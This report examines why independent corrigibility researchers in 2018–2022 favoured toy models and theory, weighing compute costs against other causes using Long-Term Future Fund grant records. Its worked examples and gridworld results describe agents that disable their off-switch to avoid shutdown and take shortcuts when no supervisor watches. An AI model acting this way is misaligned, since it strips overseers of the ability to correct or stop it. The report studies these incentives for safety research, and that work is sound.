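# Why independent corrigibility researchers without large computers worked on toy models and theory

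## The claim and how cases can test it

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its legitimate overseers without resisting or undermining either. It is a topic in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm as they grow more capable. From about 2018 to 2022, many people worked on corrigibility and the related subjects of impact measures and power-seeking outside the large AI laboratories, on small grants, doctoral stipends or savings. They mostly wrote theorems, essays and small simulations, and few worked with the large neural networks that companies were training at the time. One explanation is that their grants paid for a person's time but not for computing or engineers, so they could not use large models. This is plausible, but there are competing explanations.

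The term corrigibility comes from a 2015 paper of that name by Nate Soares and colleagues. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four parts of their definition: a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. Much later work, including Thorstad's, focuses on shutdown. The aim is an agent that stops on request, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the competence requirement, a machine that does nothing would solve the problem.

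An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an action changes the world or the agent's own abilities, so that designers can penalise large side effects. In the simplest form, the agent maximises its reward minus λ times its impact, where λ sets how heavily side effects count. A robot penalised this way has a reason to walk round a vase even if its designers never mentioned vases. The main difficulty is deciding which changes to count.

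Power-seeking means choosing actions that keep or widen one's ability to achieve many different goals. The worry about it rests on the argument that agents with very different final goals may all resist shutdown, because some means, such as staying switched on, raise the chance of achieving many of those goals. Thorstad traces this argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He objects that an agent can have several goals at once, which may include respect for human wishes, so self-preservation can serve one goal and damage another.

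### A three-state example

Much of the theory uses Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP models choice over time using states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a cleaning robot has three states: *running*, with a working off-button; *tampered*, still running but with a disabled button; and *off*. In the running state, it can either clean or cut the button's wire. Cleaning earns 1 point per step, but each time there is a 10% chance that the overseer presses the button and the robot moves to the off state, where it stays and earns nothing. Cutting the wire takes one step, earns 0 points and always moves the robot to the tampered state, where it cleans for 1 point per step forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

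A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected discounted reward. If the robot always cleans and never touches the wire, its expected total V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 5.3. The tampered state is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but the robot reaches it one step later, so cutting the wire is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal policy therefore cuts the wire, even though the robot gets no reward for survival itself. The result depends on the numbers. If the discount factor is below about 0.76, future rewards count too little to justify cutting the wire, and the optimal policy is to keep cleaning.

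The example can also test a remedy called utility indifference, without a computer. Suppose the designers give the robot, at shutdown, exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. Cleaning is now worth 10 and cutting the wire 9, so the robot leaves the button alone, but only because cutting the wire uses up a step of work. If tampering earned slightly more reward than cleaning, the robot would tamper again. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reaches much the same conclusion with small worked examples. A simple version of the scheme works when avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but it does not reliably remove the incentive to get around the button.

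A gridworld is a small simulated board of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. It is usually an MDP with somewhat more states. A five-by-five board with an agent and one movable box has 600 arrangements, few enough for an ordinary laptop to compute the optimal policy exactly. Gridworlds and small MDPs are both toy models, which are simplified systems that researchers study in place of the system they care about.

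*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that knows its estimate of what is valuable may be wrong, and identifies situations in which the optimal policy lets a human switch the agent off. Training a real neural network is not guaranteed to produce the optimal policy, so results from simplified models like this one need a further argument before they apply to trained systems.

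### The claim and its rivals

The claim has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first is that independent researchers chose toy models and theory because they lacked engineers and compute (the processing capacity needed to train or run a model). The second is that this choice affected the research, either by helping it or by distorting it.

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sorted existing alignment research into pen-and-paper conceptual work, gridworlds and games, and mainstream safety work on fairly large networks. She proposed adding projects that fine-tune, or further train, an existing large model to be as helpful as possible on tasks with no simple score. The model would preferably have well over a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). She wrote that such work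 had become possible only very recently and mostly inside industry laboratories, and that the small number of organisations offering roles in it was a big bottleneck. This fits the causal claim well. However, she also wrote that researchers had no access to models that could beat humans at such tasks until about 2019, and that the field had largely formed its agendas before then. This points to a different cause, which is that researchers had nothing worth testing.

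In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky calls that cause the "lab mice problem". Current systems are not advanced enough to show the behaviours of interest, such as deceiving and manipulating people, so experiments on them resemble human medicine practised only on mice. *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of his essay, disputes this and argues that laboratory examples of the relevant dangers should be possible, perhaps already with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Karnofsky's point is stronger for the text generators of 2019, which continued a passage and did little that resembled pursuing a goal. If he is right, a generous computing budget in 2019 would have helped a corrigibility researcher very little.

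A second rival cause is the taste of funders and readers. John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, describes how to get money from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has supported many individual AI safety researchers. He expected most newcomers to get in through visible online writing that showed they understood the problem, with posts on the discussion forum LessWrong as the central example. A well-explained theorem shows this and needs no computing budget. Wentworth did not rule out experiments, and advised people who ran them to sketch the theory behind them. He also reported that the LTFF complained of having too few good projects to fund. This counts against the compute explanation, at least for 2021, though a fund with money left over for salaries might still have been unwilling to pay for a cluster and two engineers.

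Researchers may instead have done the work they were trained to do and liked doing. Wentworth told newcomers to use knowledge that others in the field lacked, and gave systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics as his own sources. He warned that someone had probably already thought of ideas built on programming and some machine learning. Advice like that steers people away from methods that need compute. Beliefs about AI also favored theory. A commenter on the LessWrong post *PSA* recalls an earlier assumption that general AI would need fundamental insights into intelligence, and judges that it now seems false. Anyone who held that assumption had a good reason to do theory, whatever their budget. *A note about differential technological development* gives a reason to start conceptual work early, which is that each step tends to depend on the one before, whereas many people can observe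 current systems in parallel.

The remaining rival explanation is that researchers feared speeding up AI. A striking experiment may show companies what their models can do, and so attract investment. Cotra took this objection seriously but thought the numbers weakened it. Total spending on AI was about a hundred times spending on the kind of work she proposed, so each extra dollar spent on that work would have to attract about $100 of general investment to increase both by the same proportion. She conceded that exciting demonstrations spur investment more than written arguments do. A researcher less persuaded by her arithmetic could reasonably have kept working on theory.

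The claim that toy models helped should be checkable, for instance by whether they ruled out bad proposals with little compute or led to predictions that later held for large models. *Human Control* (2023) reports that no algorithm had yet given a system the incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples, and a proposal that fails on paper does not need a larger test. The claim that toy models distorted the research would mean that researchers chose questions because they could answer them in a small gridworld. *The Field of AI Alignment* accuses most alignment researchers of searching under the streetlight, where looking is easy. That criticism could also apply to research on chatbots behind a paid interface, since they are convenient to study too.

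### When outsiders could use a capable model

The causal claim depends on when each kind of access to models became available. Running a model on one's own machine, querying it through a company's interface, and fine-tuning it became possible at different times.

- **2019.** OpenAI released the weights (the trained parameters) of its text generator GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records versions of 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters between February and August, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* completed the series in November. The download was free; users supplied the hardware.
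- **October 2020.** OpenAI began charging users of its test programme for GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters that it kept on its own computers. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* gives $100 a month for 2 million tokens (word fragments) and 8 cents for each further thousand. Synced (2020) reported worries that this would shut out start-ups.
- **November 2021.** OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries.
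- **2022.** Open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and modify, reached GPT-3's size with BLOOM, at 176 billion parameters. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* also lists smaller ones from EleutherAI and Meta, and gives the old price of the largest GPT-3 model as 6 cents per thousand tokens.
- **March 2023.** OpenAI offered the model behind ChatGPT to developers at a tenth of the price of its previous best, as Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, noted.
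- **December 2023.** Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, described fine-tuning as increasingly accessible, since downloadable weights spare the user the prohibitive cost of the original training.
- **2026.** Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, put 63,000 shutdown tests to seven frontier and open-weight models through a commercial interface.

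Fine-tuning prices are harder to date. Microsoft's undated *Azure OpenAI Legacy Pricing* lists training at $84 per compute hour for the largest GPT-3-class model and $20 for the smallest.

Querying a large model was never very expensive compared with a salary. A thousand trials of 2,000 tokens each would have used up one $100 monthly plan in October 2020. The same experiment costs $4 at the $2 per million tokens that OpenAI's *davinci-002* page lists for GPT-3's replacement. So from late 2020 on, lack of compute was a weak reason for anyone OpenAI admitted not to query a large model. It was a much better reason not to train or modify one, and the waiting list was a separate barrier. Falling costs don't close the gap with the laboratories either, because outsiders catch up with older models while the laboratories build better ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the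 Diffusion of AI Capabilities* finds that cheaper and more efficient compute lets more people train a model of a given performance, but also raises the performance each developer can reach.

### Who counts as independent

Wentworth defines independent research as self-employment, usually with an agenda of one's own, and distinguishes it from the work of people who are technically self-employed but follow a mentor's programme. Equipment matters as much as agenda for testing the compute explanation, so this report counts researchers as independent if no laboratory sets their agenda or supplies the equipment for it, and they live on grants, a stipend or savings. Affiliation lines don't reliably show who meets this definition. Bucknall, for example, signed the fine-tuning paper as "Independent" alongside co-authors at Cambridge and Mila, a Quebec research institute.

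A doctoral student on an outside grant is the borderline case. The student may choose the topic freely and have no engineers, but the university provides a supervisor and perhaps a share of a computing cluster. Alex Turner, who held a 2019 LTFF grant, was one such student. It seems fairest to count these students as independent in their choice of research and to check case by case what computing they had.

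### The two-by-two test

Sorting cases by resources and by method gives four cells. The entries say what to expect if compute was the main cause.

| | Toy model or theory | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| **Little compute** | Most independent researchers | Almost nobody at first, then arrivals as access gets cheap |
| **Ample compute** | Few cases, each one evidence against the explanation | Most well-equipped researchers |

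Poor researchers with toy models prove almost nothing, because every rival cause predicts them too. The rivals come apart elsewhere in the table.

If researchers used toy models and theory because no suitable large model existed, their choice of method should depend on the date and not on their budget. Well-equipped laboratories would also have used gridworlds, and both groups would have moved to large models at about the same time. If the reason was compute, laboratories would have moved first and outsiders would have followed as prices fell. Cotra expected something similar, with gridworlds probably fading away as larger models became more practical to work with. The two explanations differ only for the years when laboratories had a capable model and outsiders did not, roughly 2019 to 2021, so only cases from that short period can distinguish them.

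If funders and readers drove the choice, a researcher with ample compute who wrote for the same forums would still produce theory, and a change in what funders wanted would change methods even if budgets stayed the same. If training and taste drove it, people would keep their methods when their resources changed, so a mathematician who gained a cluster would go on proving theorems. The best test of this is to observe one person before and after such a change. If fear of advancing capabilities drove it, people with that fear would avoid large models even when a test cost a few dollars, and we would expect some of them to have said so at the time. Stated reasons may be unreliable, though, because it is more flattering to write that an experiment was too dangerous to run than that it was too expensive.

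Selection makes the bottom row hard to interpret. Laboratories hire people who want to work on large models, so well-equipped researchers' use of them could reflect taste as easily as compute. The informative cases are well-equipped researchers who chose toy models and poorly equipped ones who found a way to use large models. A few such cases can refute the idea that compute fully explains the choice, but they cannot show how much of it compute explains.

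## What the 2019 grants paid for

The compute explanation is partly a claim about money, and the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wrote up individual grants, often quoting the application alongside their own doubts about it. The fund's payout report *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grantees, who received $875,150 in total. The managers had recommended two more grants, totaling $48,000, but private donors funded those instead.

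That spring, after taking applications for about a month, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and its managers reopened the call for another two weeks. Three organisations shared $250,000, and three forecasting projects shared $167,000. Five individuals doing or learning to do technical AI safety research received $130,000 between them, about 15% of the total granted. Four got $30,000 each and the fifth got $10,000.

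### Turner's application

Alex Turner, then a third-year doctoral student in computer science, received one of the $30,000 grants. He lived on a teaching assistantship and asked for one or more trimesters of funding so he could focus more on alignment research. In effect, the grant replaced his teaching income. The published part of his application does not mention hardware, cloud computing or an engineer.

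His plans did not obviously require large computers. The previous summer he had designed Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP), an impact measure that penalises changes in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. He now wanted to produce publishable material for his thesis and to think deeply about corrigibility and mild optimisation (getting an agent to settle for a good enough result). Both were on the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works largely on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

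Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, also worked on LessWrong. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, he praised how Turner had entered the field. Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, asked early for advice on what to study, started on open problems before finishing the standard background reading, and written his ideas up clearly. Turner had also recently collaborated with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

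Habryka was much less keen on the research itself. He thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and said that several other researchers agreed. He worried that it could draw attention away from better approaches and bring dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. He wrote that the grant endorsed Turner's way of working, not his research direction. Other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about impact measures, and without their support he would probably have recommended less money or none.

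Habryka funded a topic he doubted, which is evidence against the idea that funders pushed researchers towards toy models by favouring particular topics. His preferences about working habits may have had more influence. Apart from the DeepMind collaboration, everything he praised in Turner was reading, thinking or writing in public, which takes little besides time. An applicant who studied Habryka's write-up for hints would have learned to post good explanations on LessWrong, much as Wentworth advised newcomers two years later.

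The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) list of grants includes another $30,000 for Turner, to study when and why proposed AI designs seek power over their environment. A third $30,000 followed in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) round, for formalising the problem of avoiding side effects. By then Habryka was more open to impact measures, though still sceptical. He had also come to think that a promising approach many people doubt is generally better to pursue than one already known to be good, because fewer others will take it up. Turner received $90,000 from the three grants, and all three project descriptions are for theoretical work.

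### Grants for theory, and one for machine learning

Three of the other $30,000 grants in April 2019 went to what Alex Zhu, the manager who wrote them up, called "deconfusion" research. Deconfusion means making a muddled concept clear enough to reason about before anyone tries to build something with it.

Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to understand two machine learning concepts by studying them in biology. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without doing serious damage, and robustness to distributional shift means continuing to behave well when conditions differ from those in training. He noted in his application that most mutations neither kill the organism nor wreck its ecosystem, even though both are enormously complex. He hoped that explaining how this happens in nature would clarify what the same properties would mean in an AI system.

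Anand Srinivasan's project was to use facts about an AI system's architecture and training to find out what it can and cannot represent internally. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, works with board patterns and sequences of future moves, which he argued are too limited to express a plan for taking over the world. Engineers already make such judgements informally, but he thought this was unreliable because powerful optimisation finds unexpected solutions and competition gives companies a motive to persuade themselves that their systems are safe. He wanted a framework in which researchers could prove what a system can and cannot represent.

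David Girardo's proposal was the most abstract. He planned to look for the building blocks of hierarchical abstractions, drawing on type theory, category theory, differential geometry and theoretical neuroscience.

Zhu said briefly that he found all three directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to these people. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the quality of the work, and one of them had also recommended Girardo. MIRI received $50,000 in the same round, and Habryka described its approach in the Long-Term Future Fund's report as an attempt to create fundamental theory in the tradition of Turing and Shannon. So the people who would judge the three projects were mostly known for theory, which gave a grantee who hoped for a renewal a good reason to produce some, whatever equipment he could afford.

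The grantees' backgrounds also suggest that they wanted to do theory and didn't choose it only because they lacked engineers. Kunapuli had spent six months as co-founder and chief operating officer of an AI hardware start-up. Srinivasan had worked on image classification, then founded a software company with Zhu, where he was chief technology officer and managed six engineers for two years. Both men knew how technical teams build things, and both proposed conceptual research. This evidence isn't conclusive, since neither could bring a former company's staff along and $30,000 would not have hired replacements for long.

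The $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis was the closest of the five to ordinary machine learning. Lummis planned to write from-scratch implementations of well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a neural network by rewarding its actions. He also planned to work through textbooks, read the alignment literature and attend an AI safety reading group at Mila before starting a doctorate. It was the smallest grant of the round, and Habryka felt less confident about it than about any other grant he recommended.

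Habryka came close to stating the fear of speeding up AI. He wrote that a conventional academic path could easily lead newcomers straight into research on contemporary AI capabilities, meaning work that makes current systems more able. He generally thought such research had negative value even when people concerned about safety did it, though he was somewhat uncertain. He offered this as a reason to give students time to think about safety first, not as a reason to refuse anyone a computer, and in the same paragraphs he recommended money for someone to learn deep reinforcement learning. Still, a manager who held this view might well have scrutinized a request to train large models more closely than a request for a year of mathematics.

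### Who asked for compute or engineers

The fund's managers were willing to pay for technical staff, but in the April 2019 round they did so for forecasting software. Ozzie Gooen received $70,000 to hire a software engineer for Foretold, his forecasting website. He had written in his application that engineers can be costly. Anthony Aguirre received $70,000 of the $150,000 he requested to expand the forecasting site Metaculus, and Habryka hoped he would use it to hire someone who could program. Each grant was more than twice the size of Turner's.

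A few months later, the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report covered 13 grantees and $415,697, including $10,000 for Joar Skalse, an undergraduate at Oxford. Skalse wanted to replicate machine learning papers and build his own systems. He asked for compute, writing that he needed to train large models and run lengthy reinforcement learning experiments to do this effectively. He also asked for help to stay in Oxford during the vacations and to attend conferences.

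Skalse had asked for machines to train models on, but Habryka recommended the grant because he hoped Skalse would produce more theory. Skalse had co-written a conceptual paper on mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. Habryka considered the paper probably the second most important piece of writing on AI alignment of the previous year, and he thought conceptual clarification was probably the most important type of alignment research. The write-up doesn't show how much of the $10,000 went on compute, but the grant would not have bought much compute alongside rent in Oxford.

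In its May 2021 round, the Long-Term Future Fund granted David Krueger $200,000 for computing resources and doctoral students at his new AI safety group in Cambridge. Adam Gleave, who wrote the fund's report on the grant, found that the laboratory Krueger was joining had about two graphics processors per student, scattered over many small servers and workstations. A student there told Gleave that the shortage limited which experiments people could run and wasted their time. This is the best direct evidence in the grant records that a lack of compute restricted safety research. Since this was the situation at one of the best-known universities in the world, people working alone were presumably no better off. Krueger could divide the money between machines and students as he liked, and the fund expected to get back up to $120,000 if another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also supported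 him.

The same round included $48,000 for two research engineers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university research group in Berkeley. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who worked at MIRI, argued that it would be a waste for CHAI's alignment researchers to spend much of their time on engineering. Someone who believed the compute explanation would likely reason the same way, but Hubinger applied this reasoning to an established group with students ready to run experiments.

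| Grant | Round | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joar Skalse | August 2019 | $10,000 | Compute, vacation living costs, conferences |
| David Krueger | May 2021 | $200,000, with up to $120,000 expected back | Compute and doctoral students |
| CHAI | May 2021 | $48,000 | Two research engineers |

These are the only AI safety research grants listed as paying for compute or research engineers in five rounds from April 2019 to July 2021. The other two rounds are *November 2020* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020), worth $505,000, and *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), worth $982,469. Together the five rounds distributed about $4.4 million in roughly 90 grants. The two grants listed as paying for compute total $210,000, just under 5% of that money, but the true share spent on compute was lower because both grants also paid for other things. Adding CHAI's engineers raises the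 figure to about 6%. The fund also made grants outside these five rounds, such as the $488,350 it gave to 13 grantees in *April 2020* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020).

Nearly all of that money for machines and engineers went to university groups. The exception was Skalse, who was still a student. The published write-ups of these five rounds include no request for a graphics processor from a self-employed researcher.

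### How the managers valued theory and time

The 2020 and 2021 rounds matter more for the causal question than the April 2019 round does. When Turner first applied, OpenAI had only begun to release GPT-2, so a bigger grant could not have given him a capable language model to study, though it could have paid for larger reinforcement learning experiments of the kind Skalse had in mind. By late 2020, outsiders could pay to query GPT-3 if OpenAI approved them, but the fund's grants to individuals had changed little.

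In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to develop a mathematical theory of AI and its alignment. That was more than three times Turner's grant, so the managers were willing to give theorists larger sums. Habryka said it was the grant he was most excited about in that round, though he did not fully understand her agenda and relied on references from MIRI and elsewhere. In the same report the fund committed up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo, who had been a research engineer at DeepMind, to take a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning. Asya Bergal, who handled the grant, expected that he would otherwise have kept doing mostly engineering there, and was excited to let him work on philosophy full time.

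Ngo left one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world to do conceptual work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people did such work because they lacked access to large computers. He may have given up less than it seems, since a research engineer does not decide how the laboratory uses its computers. Even so, he and the fund both thought his time was better spent on concepts.

Some managers preferred theory even when an applicant proposed an experiment. In May 2021 David Reber received $3,273 to build a working demonstration of a cautious agent that Michael Cohen and a colleague had described mathematically. Hubinger expected the agent's guarantees to fail in deep learning, where designers cannot tightly control what kind of agent training produces. He funded Reber anyway, partly because he thought Reber would probably go on to do more theoretical work, which Hubinger found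 more exciting.

The fund liked theory, but it also paid for experiments when a good applicant proposed them. In the same round, Wentworth received $35,000 for tools to test the empirical claim that a wide range of trained models will form much the same concepts as people do. Four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score. Two months later, Nick Hay received $150,000 to build simulated environments at CHAI in which an AI must learn to fit in with a group. Bergal and colleagues report that Hubinger was probably more excited about this grant than about any other he wrote up that time.

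The managers most often thought they were buying a researcher's time. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Gleave guessed that an extra $20,000 a year would free a doctoral student to do 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. He would happily pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, would weakly favour paying $100, and would lean against $200. He made no similar estimate of what another graphics processor would add to Krueger's group. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund also considered the value of a researcher's time in a later grant to Turner. Its *Alexander Turner* page describes the stipend as on the high side, justified partly by what he could have earned in industry.

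A count of compute grants can leave out researchers who had poor equipment but received money for living costs. One doctoral student, who received up to $40,000 in November 2020, could not afford a new laptop on a low university salary. The fund listed this grant as career support.

### Missing records, and requests nobody made

The public record becomes less complete over time. That $40,000 grant was the first the fund made anonymously, and in the same report the managers offered to refer applicants who disliked publicity to private donors who don't publish their grants. They referred two grants worth $120,000 in the following round. From July 2021, grantees could opt out of public reporting altogether. Any count for 2022 and early 2023 therefore depends partly on who agreed to be included, and researchers running commercially sensitive experiments had more reason to decline than those working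 on theory.

A bigger gap is that the payout reports leave out rejected applications. If ten people had asked for $100,000 of cloud computing in 2019 and the fund had turned them all down, the reports would look the same. The fund also published only excerpts from successful applications, sometimes lightly edited. Turner could have mentioned computing in a part that the managers cut, although it would be odd for them to leave out a large budget item.

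Habryka wrote in April 2019 that grant recipients had to spend the money legally and on the project they had applied for, but that his own hopes for a grant did not restrict them further. Turner was therefore free to rent graphics processors with his $30,000, but doing so would have used money meant to free him from teaching. The claim that grants did not pay for compute is probably most accurate if it means that the grants were about the size of a modest income, so recipients who spent money on computing would have had less to live on.

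The managers also had little power to change what people proposed. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report that he could choose among applicants but could do little to start new projects, though he often had ideas for projects he would rather have funded. He was unsure whether to publish a list of them because he did not want applicants to tailor their plans too closely to his interests. A payout report therefore mainly shows what applicants thought to ask for.

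Turner may have left compute out of his application because his research did not need it, or he may have chosen such research because he never imagined that a small charitable fund would pay for a cluster. The application does not show which. Hubinger, one of the fund's managers, wrote in May 2021 that he did not think AI safety was very short of funds, and that the LTFF could probably raise the necessary money if it found good opportunities. But the fund had spent only $1.4 million in 2020, and most of its past grants were for tens of thousands of dollars. An independent researcher who looked at those grants could reasonably have concluded that a large computing budget was not worth requesting. Skalse's application shows only that a small request for compute did not stop the managers from funding an applicant they already liked.

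## Impact measures in gridworlds, at a university and at DeepMind

A comparison with DeepMind gives some indication of what Turner would have done with more computing power, which grant records cannot show. Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues there worked on the same problem in the same years. Both groups wanted a general penalty for side effects, and both tested their proposals in gridworlds. DeepMind could have used much larger simulations, so its reasons for choosing small ones help show whether limited computing power explains Turner's choice of gridworlds.

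### DeepMind's test boards

In November 2017, the year before Turner designed AUP, DeepMind released a free set of environments for checking whether a learning agent behaves safely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes boards of at most ten squares by ten. The agent usually heads for a goal worth 50 points, and on most boards it loses a point for every step. Each run, or episode, lasts at most 100 steps.

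On each board, the agent learns from a visible reward, and the researchers judge it by a hidden performance function that reflects what they want. The two differ on the boards for interruptibility, side effects, absent supervisors and reward gaming, so an agent there can earn the maximum reward while behaving badly. On the other boards the two are the same, but a high score is hard to earn reliably.

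| Problem | What happens on the board |
|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | A button disables a square that may stop the agent |
| Side effects | The shortest path pushes a box into a corner |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present |
| Reward gaming | Shuttling over one square earns as much as sailing round the course; on another board, a bucket over the agent's head makes dry tomato plants look watered |
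| Self-modification | Whisky earns 5 points and makes most later moves random |
| Distributional shift | A lava lake moves by one square between training and testing |
| Adversaries | A friend or an enemy hides the reward in one of two boxes |
| Safe exploration | The agent must learn its way round an island without touching the water |

The interruptibility board is the closest to corrigibility. The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses a square that, half the time, freezes the agent until the episode ends. A 12-step detour crosses a button that disables this square. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the boards, reports scores for uninterrupted runs of 42 on the direct route and 38 on the detour. A frozen agent keeps losing a point per step and finishes at about −100. The visible reward therefore strongly favours disabling the off-switch,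 since the direct route averages roughly −29 and the detour earns 38.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, using small networks of two 100-unit layers. Both agents pushed the box into the corner, and both took the shortcut when the supervisor was away. A2C also learned to press the button that disabled its off-switch, but Rainbow did not. Earlier theory had predicted that Rainbow's type of learning would be indifferent to interruptions, although the researchers had to adjust the program so that it learned from the moves the agent actually made. Even this small experiment showed that the choice of learning algorithm can determine whether an agent disables its off-switch.

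The researchers kept the boards small to clarify the nature of each problem, and did not mention cost as a reason. A simple board makes the learning easy and leaves fewer competing explanations for what the agent does. They also treated the boards as minimal safety checks, reasoning that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a tiny board is unlikely to behave safely in a more complicated environment. They accepted that passing was much weaker evidence than failing, since simple gridworlds leave out every problem that comes from complexity, and they hoped to move on to three-dimensional worlds with physics. They could have started with DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional training environment that DeepMind already had and that they cited as an example of how shared environments speed up research.

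The gridworld format affected which problems Leike and colleagues studied. They left out interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network), the supervision of tasks too large for a person to check, and several other subjects. They said these were harder to express as gridworlds, not that they were unimportant. Critics of toy models worry about this kind of distortion, which in this case occurred at a laboratory with plenty of compute.

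### Two formulas for impact

Both impact measures started from the side-effects board. Its shortest path takes five steps and scores 45, but it pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A seven-step path pushes the box sideways and scores 43. The hidden performance function takes 10 points off for the corner, which gives the short path a performance score of 35. An impact measure should discourage pushing the box into the corner without the designers having to write that penalty into the visible reward.

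Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

reward received = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the ordinary reward for the task, s is the state the agent has just brought about, and s′ is a baseline state that stands for what would otherwise have happened. The function d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets how much that matters. Their own version of d is relative reachability:

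d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of them, and Σₓ sums over every state x in S. Reach(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. If the best route takes N steps, Reach equals γ to the power N, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, Reach equals 0. Taking the larger of the difference and 0 counts losses and ignores gains, so the penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states.

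AUP compares abilities to achieve goals instead of abilities to reach states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, define it in three lines:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task's reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, numbered i, each with its own reward function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing only that goal as well as possible. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so gains and losses both count. SCALE turns the result into a proportion, so the penalty weight λ doesn't need to change if a goal's rewards are in the thousands.

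The agent tracks how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals, without ever pursuing them, and is penalised for actions that change this ability. The designers hope that an agent which preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will also preserve its ability to achieve the goal they should have given it. Turner later used a similar average over goals to define POWER, his formal measure of power. Krakovna and colleagues point out that AUP generalises relative reachability under certain conditions. If the agent has one auxiliary goal per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state, AUP and relative reachability measure much the same thing.

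### A crate in the corner

Suppose a robot has to reach a door and a crate blocks the way. Pushing the crate down into a corner opens a short route worth 10 points, and pushing it sideways opens a longer route worth 9. A robot with no penalty pushes the crate into the corner.

The designers now add two auxiliary goals, getting the crate onto a mark on the floor and getting the robot to a charger. Each goal earns 10 points once, and each step of delay cuts that reward by 10%. If the robot does nothing for one step and then pursues a goal, the delay is three steps for the crate goal and two for the charger goal, so the goals are worth 7.29 and 8.10 points. After a sideways push, the delays are five steps and three. After a push into the corner, the robot can never get the crate onto the mark, but the delay for the charger goal is only one step.

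| Action | Crate goal | Charger goal | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7.29 | 8.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Push sideways | 5.90 | 7.29 | 2.20 | 0.14 |
| Push into corner | 0 | 9.00 | 8.19 | 0.53 |

SCALE is 7.29 + 8.10 = 15.39. With λ set to 5, and counting only the penalty for the push itself, the corner route is worth 10 − 5 × 0.53, or about 7.3 points. The sideways route is worth 9 − 5 × 0.14, or about 8.3, so the robot now takes the longer route. Most of the corner penalty comes from the crate goal, which the push makes impossible. The other 0.90, before dividing by SCALE, comes from the robot's *improved* access to the charger, because AUP also penalises gains.

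If λ is below about 2.6, the robot still chooses the push into the corner. If it is above about 63, the penalty for even the sideways push exceeds the reward for the task, so the robot does nothing. Designers have to find a value between these limits without knowing in advance which side effects the robot might cause.

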